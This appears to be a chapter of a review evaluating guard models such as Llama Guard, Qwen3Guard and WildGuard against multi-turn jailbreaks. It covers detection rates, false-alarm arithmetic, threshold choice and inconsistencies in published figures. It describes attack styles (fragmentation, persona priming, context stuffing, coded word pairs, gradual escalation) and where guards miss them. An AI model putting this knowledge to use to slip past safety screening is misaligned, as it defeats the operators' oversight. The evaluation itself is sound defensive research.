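| LLM-Fuzzer | 82.0% | 1.0% | 41.0% |
| DrAttack | 78.0% | 33.0% | 9.0% |
| MultiJail | 25.4% | 18.7% | 19.4% |
| ActorAttack | 23.8% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| X-Teaming | 96.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |

DrAttack is consistent with this argument. It splits a request into fragments that look harmless, but the reply combines them, and WildGuard catches most of the replies. For the multi-turn attacks, however, screening replies worked no better than screening requests. When WildGuard read the replies, it stopped about 86% of the in-the-wild attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 31% of those from ActorAttack.

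One possible reason is that GPT-4o receives the attacker's harmful goal along with the reply when it judges whether an attack has succeeded, while WildGuard does not receive the goal. WildGuard may therefore classify an explanation of how a historical attack was carried out as ordinary history, while a judge that has the goal can recognise that the explanation contains what the attacker wanted.

A conversation from Tan and colleagues shows how a guard can miss harm when it judges a reply alone. A user wants to stay on a lonely person's mind and asks for a series of messages to send whenever the person doesn't reply. The chatbot writes a schedule of friendly notes, the first of which asks how the person's week is going. That note seems harmless by itself. The harm comes from the purpose, which the user explained two turns earlier, so a guard that reads only the chatbot's reply has little evidence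 of it. The same problem arises when an attacker splits harmful content across several replies.

Reply screening still has the advantage of fewer false alarms. When WildGuard protected Llama 3, 15.0% of ActorAttack attempts succeeded with request screening and 14.8% with reply screening. Its false positive rate on OR-Bench was about 12% for requests and 2% for replies. An operator who can run only one check would therefore get about the same protection from these attacks, with far fewer false alarms, by screening replies. However, reply screening has to wait for the target model to finish, and Wang and colleagues found it consistently slower than request screening.

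An operator could also check both requests and replies. Of the 136 successful ActorAttack attempts against Llama 3, WildGuard stopped 46 by reading requests and 47 by reading replies. Using both checks would lower the success rate to about 15% if the 46 were all among the 47, or to about 7% if the two groups did not overlap. Wang and colleagues did not test the combination, and their X-Teaming results suggest that neither check would stop many attacks from an attacker who adapts.

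### How false alarms add up

Judging every message separately also lets false alarms accumulate. If the guard flags a proportion *f* of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless messages is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the operator screens both requests and replies, the guard checks 20 messages in a ten-turn conversation. When *f* is 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

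| False positive rate per message | 10 messages | 20 messages | 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

To limit false alarms to 1% of 20-message conversations, an operator would need a guard that wrongly flags only about one harmless message in 2,000 (0.05%). Public benchmarks with a few hundred harmless examples can't measure a rate that low. WildGuard's false-alarm rates on OR-Bench are far higher, but ordinary conversations contain fewer provocative questions and should cause fewer false alarms.

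Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose 10% of users ask about sensitive subjects, such as drug doses or computer security, and the guard wrongly flags 10% of their messages but none from anyone else. The average false-alarm rate is still 1% per message. Over 20 messages, about 9% of all conversations would contain a false alarm, half as many as if errors were independent. But 88% of the users who ask about sensitive subjects would have at least one message blocked. A guard with a low average false-alarm rate can therefore make a chatbot almost unusable for nurses or security staff.

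The operator could instead wait for a second flag before stopping the conversation. With independent errors at 1% per message, the chance of two or more false alarms in 20 messages is 1.7%. But waiting lowers recall. If an attack contains five suspicious messages and the guard flags each with 30% probability, at least one flag appears in 83% of attacks, but two or more appear in 47%. Waiting also lets the first flagged message through, which may be the one with the harmful content.

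## Detection when the model sees the whole conversation

When a guard model receives the whole conversation, its input includes the earlier messages that can make a later one harmful. Few evaluators have tested unmodified guards this way. The most direct test comes from a July 2026 study by Mishra and colleagues, which is mainly about their own small detector, CRA-Net. For comparison, they ran Llama Guard 3 1B and Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B, the smallest models in their families, on complete transcripts. Qwen3Guard's published scores are close to perfect, but two of them are inconsistent with each other.

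### Synthetic attacks and their harmless twins

The synthetic test uses an enlarged version of CRA-Bench with 2,000 eight-turn conversations. It has 200 attacks and 200 harmless "twins" for each of five kinds of attack. Mishra and colleagues set aside a fifth of the conversations for testing. The table gives each guard's AUROC.

| Kind of attack | What the user does | Llama Guard 3 1B | Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B |
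|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Asks for pieces of a prohibited answer, then for a synthesis | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Conditioning | Keeps reframing a restricted request until the chatbot gives way | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Aggregation | Collects details about a person | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Persona priming | Sets up an unrestricted character, then asks it for harmful content | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Context stuffing | Places a harmful request between long harmless ones | 1.000 | 1.000 |
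| All five | | 0.996 | 0.992 |

The confidence intervals for the overall scores are 0.984 to 1.000 for Llama Guard and 0.979 to 1.000 for Qwen3Guard, so the test does not show that either guard is better.

The attacks may simply be easy to recognise. A score that measures only how far a conversation has moved from its opening topic reached 0.999 on fragmentation. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, scored 1.000 on an earlier version with three kinds of attack. All the conversations come from templates that GPT-4o-mini paraphrased, whereas real attackers are less uniform.

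Llama Guard's perfect score on context stuffing is odd because the harmful request is in the middle of the conversation, and Llama Guard 3's standard prompt contains an instruction to assess only the last user message. A guard that followed this instruction should have labelled most of these attacks safe. Mishra and colleagues do not describe how they formatted the transcripts. They may have entered each one as a single user message, in which case the last message contained the whole conversation. Other evaluators have reported changing the instruction. *TRACE* (2026), for example, gave Llama Guard 3 8B whole conversations and instructed it to consider how the user's requests were evolving.

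### CoSafe attacks against ordinary chats

Mishra and colleagues' second test used the 750 gradual CoSafe attacks and 222 harmless ShareGPT chats described earlier. Every conversation has three user turns, so length doesn't distinguish the attacks from the harmless chats.

| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 0.997 | 100% |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 16.2% |
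| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.695 | 100% |
| Simple score from topic drift, named entities and refusals | 0.063 | 98.7% |

Llama Guard's score fell from 0.996 on the synthetic conversations to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's stayed near the maximum. Mishra and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests alone would not have revealed Llama Guard's weakness, and they recommend Qwen3Guard when an operator has the resources to run a guard on full transcripts.

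However, a detector could score well here just by telling the two collections apart, which even a simple score can do. The one in the last row of the table has an AUROC of 0.063, meaning that it ranked the harmless chat above the attack in about 94% of pairs. Reversing it would give 0.937, which is better than CRA-Net. Mishra and colleagues attribute such a result, in a similar test with fewer harmless chats, to the wider range of topics in ShareGPT. A measure of how much a conversation changes topic can therefore separate the two groups without recognising any harm.

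This is a greater concern for a trained detector than for an unmodified guard, which was not trained to distinguish CoSafe from ShareGPT. For the guards, the more likely problem is that the harmless chats are too easy. A guard can correctly pass a chat about spreadsheets and still flag a worried relative's question about schizophrenia, the condition in one of the CoSafe attacks. For some other tests, Mishra and colleagues removed ShareGPT chats that contained unsafe keywords. If they did the same here, they removed the chats most likely to cause false alarms. Harmless versions of the CoSafe dialogues, with the same opening turns and an innocent final question, would make a much harder test.

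Llama Guard's lower score may also have little to do with the multi-turn format. The CoSafe questions come from BeaverTails. When Harsh and colleagues ran guards on BeaverTails prompts as single messages, Llama Guard 4 flagged 63% and Qwen3Guard 4B in strict mode flagged 95%. Those are different versions and sizes, but the gap suggests that Qwen3Guard's policy covers more of this material. Mishra and colleagues did not run either guard on the final message alone, so we can't tell from their results whether the earlier turns helped.

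### Why the published figures conflict

According to the table, both guards flagged every harmless chat at 90% recall. For Qwen3Guard, this is incompatible with an AUROC of 0.997.

Take the highest threshold at which the guard flags at least 90% of the attacks. If it also flags every harmless chat, then no harmless chat scores below that threshold. Fewer than 90% of the attacks score above the threshold, and at best these beat every harmless chat. The remaining attacks, more than 10%, score at or below it, so at best they tie with the harmless chats. A tie counts as half, which gives an upper limit:

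AUROC ≤ 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Even the lower end of Qwen3Guard's confidence interval, 0.989, is above this limit.

Two variants of CRA-Net have a similar pair of figures elsewhere in the study, an AUROC of 1.000 and a false positive rate of 100%. Mishra and colleagues explain that these detectors gave almost every conversation a score near 1. That could produce such a pair only if the threshold came from a different set of conversations, because when it comes from the same set, the false positive rate at 90% recall depends only on the order of the scores. For the guards, Mishra and colleagues state that they calculated the false positive rate on the CoSafe and ShareGPT conversations themselves, so either at least one of Qwen3Guard's two figures is wrong or they come from different sets of scores. Until someone reruns the test and publishes the individual scores, the AUROC of 0.997 is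 weak evidence that Qwen3Guard detects these attacks.

Llama Guard's figures are compatible with each other. Mishra and colleagues do not explain how they turned the guards' answers into scores, but they may have used bare verdicts, with 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". Let *r* be the recall and *f* the false positive rate of those verdicts. A random attack outscores a random harmless chat when the guard flags only the attack, which has probability *r*(1 − *f*). The two tie when the guard flags both or neither. The AUROC is therefore

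*r*(1 − *f*) + ½[*rf* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)] = (1 + *r* − *f*)/2

An AUROC of 0.695 then means that recall was 39 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. Llama Guard might have caught 39% of the attacks with no false alarms, or 60% with a false positive rate of 21%. Both would give the same AUROC, though they would be very different guards in practice.

Bare verdicts would also explain the 100% false positive rate in the table. With only two possible scores, a guard that labels fewer than 90% of the attacks "unsafe" can reach 90% recall only if the threshold drops to zero, and then it flags everything. On this reading, the 100% comes from the scoring method, and Llama Guard's actual verdicts had a recall between 39% and 90% and a false positive rate below 51%.

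The synthetic results also suggest that Llama Guard was scored on bare verdicts. With bare verdicts and equal numbers of each kind of attack, the overall AUROC should equal the average of the five separate ones, and it does (0.996). Qwen3Guard's overall AUROC is 0.992, even though it scored 1.000 on each of the five kinds. It may have had graded scores, for example from its three severity levels. With graded scores, a guard can separate attacks from their harmless twins within every kind of attack, yet score some harmless conversations of one kind higher than attacks of another.

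The guards may also have run on only part of each test set. The confidence interval for Llama Guard's 0.695 is 0.643 to 0.741, or about ±0.05. If the scores are based only on safe/unsafe verdicts, the interval for all 972 conversations should be at most about ±0.035. On the synthetic set, the scores of 0.979 and 0.996 match one wrong verdict among 48 fragmentation conversations and 240 conversations overall, but a test set made up of a fifth of the 2,000 conversations would have 400. The difference between the two guards on the synthetic set could then be due to a single conversation.

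### Good ranking with poor detection

A guard can rank conversations well and still miss most attacks at its default threshold. Suppose it gives every attack a probability of harm between 0.10 and 0.40, and every harmless chat a probability below 0.05. Its AUROC is 1.0, but its recall at a threshold of 0.5 is zero. A threshold of 0.07 would catch every attack without a false alarm.

CRA-Net had a milder version of this problem. Mishra and colleagues chose its threshold to give 90% recall on synthetic conversations, then applied it unchanged to the CoSafe and ShareGPT test, where it flagged only 20.7% of the attacks and 1.8% of the harmless chats. The attacks usually scored higher than the harmless chats, as the AUROC of 0.919 shows, but most fell below the threshold, which had been chosen on a different kind of attack.

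An operator needs graded scores, such as the probability of Llama Guard's first word, to adjust the threshold. Recording only "safe" or "unsafe" means accepting the default threshold. Mishra and colleagues do not report whether they ran Qwen3Guard in strict or loose mode.

Lowering the threshold helps only if the model reliably scores attacks higher than harmless chats. If Llama Guard's AUROC of 0.695 was calculated from its full range of scores rather than just its safe or unsafe verdicts, a random harmless chat scores higher than a random attack in about 30% of pairs, and no threshold would separate the two groups well.

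### Setting a threshold on harmless conversations

A threshold chosen to catch a certain share of known attacks can cause far too many false alarms in ordinary use. Mishra and colleagues showed this by testing two versions of CRA-Net on 1,000 ShareGPT chats. One version, CRA-Net DA, has extra training that discourages it from relying on clues to the kind of attack.

| Detector | How they chose the threshold | Threshold | Harmless chats flagged | Synthetic attacks flagged |
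|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 90% recall on synthetic attacks | 0.509 | 80% | 90% |
| CRA-Net | At most 1% of harmless chats flagged | 0.774 | 1% or less | 64% |
| CRA-Net DA | 90% recall on synthetic attacks | 0.476 | 100% | 90% |
| CRA-Net DA | At most 1% of harmless chats flagged | 0.492 | 0% | 100% |

They sensibly recommend starting from the false alarms an operator can accept, but the last row looks better than it should. Raising a threshold can't increase recall on the same attacks, so the 90% for CRA-Net DA is probably the target from the calibration set rather than a result from the test set. Mishra and colleagues also used the same 1,000 chats to choose the threshold and to measure false alarms. Raising the threshold by only 0.016 changes the result from flagging every harmless chat to flagging none, so a small shift in the kind of chats users send could bring the false alarms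 back.

An operator of a released guard could apply the same method more carefully. The harmless conversations should come from the service where the guard will run, because a coding assistant and a health service receive different messages. The operator also needs to have people check that the conversations are harmless, especially the highest-scoring ones. If the operator instead removes every conversation with alarming words, the threshold will be too low for real traffic.

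The guard should then process these conversations as it would in use. Mishra and colleagues ran the guards once on each finished transcript, which may be too late to stop an attack. In a live chat, the guard has to run after every message, with the history up to that point, and the operator acts as soon as one score is high enough. Each conversation should therefore be judged by its highest score. Repeated runs can be fast with a small model, since Llama Guard 3 1B took about 84 milliseconds to process an eight-turn transcript in Mishra and colleagues' timing test.

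Suppose the operator has 10,000 harmless conversations and accepts false alarms in 1% of them. The operator sorts the conversations by their highest score, from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold between the 100th and the 101st, so that the guard flags 100. Because that threshold is tuned to this sample, the operator should measure the false positive rate again on other harmless conversations before measuring recall on attacks. If recall is too low, the operator can either accept more false alarms or use a better guard.

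Small samples can't show whether a guard meets a strict limit on false alarms. The CoSafe test has 222 harmless conversations, so each false alarm adds almost half a percentage point to the measured rate. Even if the guard flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. With 10,000 harmless conversations, a measured rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points.

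*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) measured false alarms on a suitable scale, but it tested a formula that adds up matches with suspicious phrases, not a guard model. The formula flagged 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). All the false alarms came from 10,000 real chats in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, where users wrote things like role-play instructions. The 66 harmless conversations that Corll constructed produced none, so testing on those alone would have greatly understated the false alarm rate.

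Corll reports tuning the formula on one set of conversations and testing it on another. But the tuning and final results have the same number of conversations, recall and false positive rate, so the two sets may not have been separate. The recall depends heavily on the attacks, which Corll assembled from known jailbreak phrases. On SafeMTData, where the messages avoid such phrases, the formula detected nothing. A well-chosen threshold limits false alarms, but it can't make the detector catch signs of harm that it doesn't measure.

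### Mental-health conversations

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that avoids the problem of mixed sources, because its harmless and risky messages come from the same people and concern the same kinds of problems. Ten licensed psychologists played patients in text conversations with a chatbot therapist, each lasting 25 minutes and at least ten messages. They used seven patient profiles and held both low-risk and high-risk conversations for each.

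Three other psychologists labelled each user message as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk to others. They could read the earlier conversation but not the chatbot's reply to the message they were judging. A guard such as Llama Guard 3 also has to judge the latest user message in light of the earlier conversation, so the labels match what it should output.

The psychologists labelled messages by the risk they indicate, whatever the topic. "I'm drowning in work" is safe, and so is an account of past trauma without signs of current danger. An earlier suicide attempt becomes a risk signal when the patient links it to present thoughts of suicide. Telling these cases apart often requires the conversation history, as it does with gradual escalation. But most of these users are not trying to manipulate the chatbot, so the labelled set tests how well a model reads context rather than how well it detects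 jailbreaks.

Farinhas and colleagues trained two guards, called MindGuard, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on synthetic therapy conversations. They report an AUROC of up to 0.982 and fewer false positives at high recall than general-purpose guards. In one of their examples, MindGuard detects a risky message that Llama Guard 3 misses. They also report that fewer adversarial conversations succeeded when the chatbot was protected by MindGuard than by general-purpose guards.

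Part of MindGuard's advantage probably comes from being trained on the same three risk categories that the psychologists used, while general-purpose guards were trained on broader content rules. An operator could make the comparison fairer by writing the clinical definitions into Llama Guard's policy, but Farinhas and colleagues point out that such guards were still trained on general categories.

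The test set is also small for measuring recall. It has 1,134 user messages from 67 conversations, and about 42 of the messages (3.7%) are unsafe, so each miss lowers recall by more than two percentage points. Because unsafe messages are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag about 38 of the unsafe messages and 55 of the safe ones.

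The three psychologists agreed unanimously on 94.4% of the messages, mostly because so many were clearly safe. They were split on the other 5.6%, or about 64 messages, which is more than the number they finally labelled unsafe. A guard that disagrees with the majority on one of these messages may still agree with one of the psychologists.

### Long records of AI agents

*AprielGuard* describes a ServiceNow test in which larger guards also received long transcripts, in this case records of AI agents. The records include user messages, plans, tool calls and intermediate reasoning, any of which can contain the unsafe content. The test has 2,553 unsafe records and 1,773 safe ones. ShieldGemma 9B flagged almost nothing, as described earlier, and most of the other guards also did badly.

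| Model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 23% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 21% | 32% (about 8% implied by its precision) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 25% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 46% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 86% | 83% |
| AprielGuard 8B, without reasoning | 77% | 2% |

The 32% reported for Llama Guard 4 is probably a mistake. It would mean that the guard flagged safe records more often than unsafe ones and had a precision of about 49%, but ServiceNow reports a precision of 79%. Granite Guardian's high recall is of little value because it flagged safe records almost as often as unsafe ones.

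In strict mode, Qwen3Guard had caught 94% of the unsafe examples in ServiceNow's ordinary safety tests, so its drop to 25% on these records is much larger than Llama Guard 3's drop from 68% to 23%. Both guards missed most of the unsafe records even though the input contained all the relevant text. However, the records don't look like chat, and a guard that judges only the last message would be correct to pass a record whose harm occurred earlier. The results therefore suggest that guards can fail on long, unfamiliar input, but they should not be used to estimate recall on jailbreak conversations.

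AprielGuard had the advantage of training on agent records, and ServiceNow built the benchmark itself. In a separate test, ServiceNow gave AprielGuard 282 texts of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, some of them multi-turn conversations, with malicious passages inserted at different points. It caught 96% of the safety risks with a false positive rate of 1%. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it caught 78%. The test included no other guard, so it can't show how much the training helped.

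### An early test with NeMo Guardrails

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports an unexpected result from giving the conversation history to NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for adding safety checks to a chatbot. The software ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, not on a released guard model, so the figures are little evidence of how Llama Guard or its competitors perform.

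The attacks used a code in which ordinary words stood for harmful ones. The user sent the word pairs one message at a time and then a coded request, so the guard needed the earlier messages to decode it. Gibbs and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the guard flagged any message. The table gives the share of attacks that got through.

| Filter | Latest message only | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
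| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% |
| The researchers' own filter with GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% |
| Either filter with GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-3.5, both filters let more attacks through when they had the conversation history. This may be because a word pair containing "bomb" stands out less in a long list of odd pairs than in a message by itself. Gibbs and colleagues similarly suspect that the filters often reacted to harmful-sounding words rather than working out the request.

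With GPT-4, NeMo Guardrails and the researchers' own filter both caught every attack, but they also flagged harmless conversations. NeMo Guardrails flagged 96.1% of entirely harmless conversations written in the same code, so it blocked nearly everything. The researchers' filter flagged only 2.1% of them, which suggests that a capable model could stop all of these attacks without blocking every coded conversation. However, it flagged 35.7% of harmless conversations that contained alarming words.

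## Prompting, compressing and retraining guard models for dialogue

Developers can try to make a released guard catch more multi-turn attacks by rewriting its prompt, shortening the conversations it receives, or training it further on labelled dialogues. Experiments with these changes also help test whether guards miss such attacks because their training data consisted of single messages.

### Asking Llama Guard where a conversation is heading

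The August 2026 paper *TRACE* proposes a way to train chatbots to resist multi-turn attacks and compares it with six existing defences, including Llama Guard 3 8B with a rewritten prompt. The guard receives the full conversation after each reply from the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a refusal replaces any reply it flags.

Under Meta's prompt, the guard assesses only the last message. Under the rewritten prompt, the guard still judges the last message, but must consider "what the cumulative intent is building toward". It must also treat a message that looks harmless by itself as unsafe if the conversation is steering towards harm.

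The test used 120 harmful goals and seven attacks. Of the less familiar attacks, Chain of Attack searches through several conversations at once, ICON hides the request in forged documents, and AMA sets up an analogy before switching to the harmful subject. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 8B, new prompt | Chatbot trained with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
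| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 89.2% | 20.8% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 49.1% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 98.3% | 94.2% | 21.7% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 70.0% | 1.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 25.8% | 20.0% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 36.5% | 19.2% |
| Average | 74.9% | 55.1% | 14.5% |

Llama Guard was on average the weakest of the six existing defences. The other five had average success rates between 31.4% and 50.6%. Llama Guard did much better against Foot-in-the-Door, where only one of the other five beat it. That attack escalates in small steps and then sends the harmful request itself, so the final reply may be easy to recognise as harmful even without the conversation history.

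These rates understate how many individual conversations the guard stopped, because each attack gets several attempts at a goal and needs only one to succeed. If three attempts would all work without a guard, and the guard stops each with 50% probability, it blocks all three for only one goal in eight. But repeated attempts probably don't explain the X-Teaming result. *TRACE* reports that X-Teaming's effort per successful attack was the same with Llama Guard as without any defence. Blocked conversations would have continued towards the seven-turn limit and raised that effort, so the guard seems to have blocked few conversations.

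Llama Guard was also the least restrictive of the six. With it in place, the chatbot fully answered 90.3% of harmless but sensitive requests, compared with 93.0% without a defence and 53.1% with STAIR, the existing defence with the lowest attack success rate. A lower threshold for Llama Guard might therefore have stopped more attacks without blocking too many harmless requests. However, the harmless requests were all single prompts, so there is no false positive rate for long conversations on sensitive subjects, where an instruction to look for a harmful direction is most likely to cause false alarms.

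The comparison doesn't include Llama Guard with Meta's prompt, so the effect of the new wording is unknown. Still, a full transcript and an explicit instruction to use it were not enough to stop most of these attacks. *SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on another multi-turn defence, similarly criticises guard models for not accounting for how turns relate over time, even when the input contains the full history. The new instruction may also conflict with Llama Guard's training to judge the last message by itself. Running both prompts on the same saved conversations, harmful and harmless, would show how much the wording matters.

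The last column of the table shows results for a chatbot that writes an assessment before each answer, listing signs of manipulation and then weighing an innocent reading of the conversation against a hostile one. Its training data included conversations from five of the seven attacks. On the other two, Foot-in-the-Door and AMA, it led Llama Guard by about 6 and 17 percentage points, much less than its average lead of 41 points.

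### The cost of processing full histories

A guard that receives the whole conversation at every turn has to reprocess the opening message each time. Mishra and colleagues consider the need for full transcripts a drawback of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) proposes keeping only the user's messages and joining them into one list, and gives a formula for how much processing this saves during training.

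Suppose a conversation has *n* turns, with *U* tokens in each user message and *R* in each reply. Some collections of attacks contain only the user's side, so a developer who wants whole conversations must first generate the replies. To write reply *k*, a chatbot reads *k* user messages and *k* − 1 earlier replies. For all the replies together, it reads

*n*(*n* + 1)/2 × *U* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *R*

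tokens. To learn to detect an attack at any stage, the guard then trains on the first turn, the first two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. This takes another

*n*(*n* + 1)/2 × (*U* + *R*)

tokens. With ten turns and 100 tokens per message, generating the replies takes 5,500 + 4,500 = 10,000 tokens and training takes 55 × 200 = 11,000, a total of 21,000. Kim compares this with 1,000 tokens for a single list of the ten user messages, which makes compression 21 times cheaper.

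Compression accounts for less than half of that saving. Some datasets already include replies, which removes the first 10,000 tokens, and the compressed version trains on one example per conversation instead of ten. The table separates these effects.

| Step, for ten turns | Whole conversation | User messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Generating replies | 10,000 tokens | 0 |
| Training on every stage | 11,000 tokens | 5,500 tokens |
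| Training on the complete conversation once | 2,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |

With equal numbers of training examples, compression only halves the number of training tokens in this example. It removes a larger share when replies are longer than user messages, as they usually are. For Kim's training set, the formula's two steps give 15.7 million tokens, 93 times the 169,000 in the compressed lists. Judging by the average length, training once on each complete conversation would take roughly 1.5 million tokens, so a like-for-like comparison gives a reduction closer to ninefold.

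A guard in use would also process 11,000 tokens over a ten-turn chat if it checked every reply with the full history, not counting the policy. The work in a model's attention layers, which compare tokens with one another, grows even faster with length. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each, which together form an input of 6,144 tokens, with about 37.7 million pairs to compare in each layer.

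Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a detector that encodes each message separately and then compares the summaries. Encoding 24 messages this way involves about 1.6 million token pairs per layer. On 14,038 test conversations, the detector had 92.1% recall and 95.9% precision, and they report that its false positive rate was half that of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model they compared it with. But it cuts every message to 256 tokens, so it would miss harmful content that appears late in a long reply.

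An operator can avoid much of the repeated work with a KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. Llama Guard's format partly suits this because the policy and older messages come first and stay the same from turn to turn. However, a cache works only as long as the text is identical from the beginning, and the opening line names the party to judge. An operator who screens both requests and replies therefore needs two caches.

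Losing the cache can cause a noticeable delay. *Context Is Not Free* (2026), a study of ordinary chat services, found that in 2,000 ShareGPT conversations, 40.3% of queries came with roughly 4,000 or more tokens of history. For a 7B model, about the size of many guards, reprocessing that history added as much as 2.5 seconds. With short inputs, the delay can be very small. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard in commercial use that limits input length, reuses cached text and outputs a single token. Its median response time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls took no more than about 61 milliseconds.

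### Retraining on whole and compressed conversations

Kim also worked with Ha on folding multi-turn attacks into a single prompt. The folded attacks still worked on many target models, so Kim reasoned that they kept the essential meaning and that a guard could learn to recognise them in that form.

Kim fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B, Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 and Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B on 779 conversations (385 unsafe and 394 safe) with an average of 10.6 user messages. The guards received either whole conversations or only the user's messages, formatted as a hyphenated list, a numbered list or Python-like code. Kim trained each guard three times per format, with different random seeds, and tested it in the format it was trained on, using 2,037 attack dialogues from SafeDialBench.

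The table gives average recall, with the lowest and highest of the three runs in brackets.

| Model | Whole conversation | Hyphenated list | Numbered list | Python-style code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1% (65.8–91.5%) | 24.1% (18.1–28.0%) | 24.5% (20.7–29.9%) | 17.2% (16.4–18.6%) |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 99.0% (97.5–100%) | 67.6% (42.6–90.1%) | 87.8% (78.5–95.7%) | 82.9% (79.3–87.6%) |
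| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 54.9% (54.9% in every run) | 93.8% (92.5–95.8%) | 33.6% (30.6–35.9%) | 30.6% (26.8–34.9%) |

Kim emphasises that compressing the input into a hyphenated list raised Qwen3Guard's recall by 38.9 points while shrinking the average input from 3,231 tokens to 173. Compression lowered recall in the other eight combinations of model and format, and Llama Guard lost more than 50 points with each format.

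The Qwen3Guard result is also hard to explain as an effect of compression. Recall was 93.8% on hyphenated lists and 33.6% on numbered lists, although both contain the same messages in the same order. If the list had simply made the attacks easier to recognise, such a small change in punctuation should not have mattered this much. When Kim trained Qwen3Guard on all three formats together, recall on hyphenated lists dropped to 31.4%.

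The baseline is also suspicious because its recall is exactly the same in all three runs. That is unlikely if each run was trained separately, and Llama Guard's runs differed by up to 26 points. Kim may have run the released Qwen3Guard without retraining it, which would give the same answers each time. The 38.9-point gain would then combine the effects of retraining and compression. The scoring would also matter in that case, because Kim counts an answer as a detection if it contains the word "unsafe". Answers of "controversial" would therefore count as safe, as in Qwen3Guard's loose mode.

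The hyphenated runs for Qwen3Guard also used seeds 1, 2 and 3, while all the others used 42, 123 and 456. Kim doesn't explain the change. The seeds should make little difference, but Kim may have done these runs separately, perhaps with other settings. Kim compares the runs with paired tests and concludes that the best compressed model statistically matches the best baseline, Nemotron given whole conversations. With only three runs each, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal. On average, the compressed model missed 6.2% of the attacks and the Nemotron baseline missed 1.0%.

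### High recall without a false positive rate

The main experiment's largest gap is that it included no harmless conversations. One Nemotron run flagged all 2,037 dialogues, so retraining may simply have made the guard much stricter. The same concern applies to Qwen3Guard's 93.8%.

Testing on real chats can expose this problem, as it did with CRA-Net. Sheta (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, studied a detector that measures how a model's internal gradients respond to a message. Its AUROC for separating human-written multi-turn jailbreaks from harmless conversations fell from 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic to 0.76 when they were real ones from WildChat. A threshold chosen on the synthetic data flagged more than 90% of the real harmless conversations.

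The SafeDialBench labels also don't closely match what some guards were built to detect. According to *SafeDialBench*, people played the user and tried to provoke unsafe answers from GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM. They could end a dialogue when the jailbreak clearly succeeded or when the chatbot firmly refused. A dialogue can therefore count as an attack even if every reply is safe. The benchmark also covers stereotypes, rudeness and mockery of religion, some of which fall outside Llama Guard's standard policy.

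Kim's description of the benchmark does not match the original. The total of 2,037 is correct for the English part, but the categories differ:

| Kim's categories | Dialogues | Original categories, English part | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 412 | Aggression | 354 |
| Fraud and deception | 389 | Legality | 343 |
| Illegal activities | 356 | Privacy | 338 |
| Sexual content | 312 | Fairness | 336 |
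| Hate and harassment | 298 | Ethics | 335 |
| Self-harm | 270 | Morality | 331 |

The rows are ordered by size and do not pair equivalent categories. Kim may have relabelled the dialogues but does not describe doing so. The paper also credits the benchmark to the wrong lead author. These problems would not change the recall figures if Kim tested the right dialogues, but they are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on those figures.

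A smaller test does include harmless conversations, with 93 of them alongside 102 attacks from Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. After training on hyphenated lists, Llama Guard 3 caught 100 of the attacks (98.0%) and wrongly flagged one harmless conversation, a false positive rate of 1.1%. The numbered list gave the same result, and the Python-style format caused one more false alarm. These figures come from a single training run, and with so few harmless conversations, the true false positive rate could plausibly be almost 6%.

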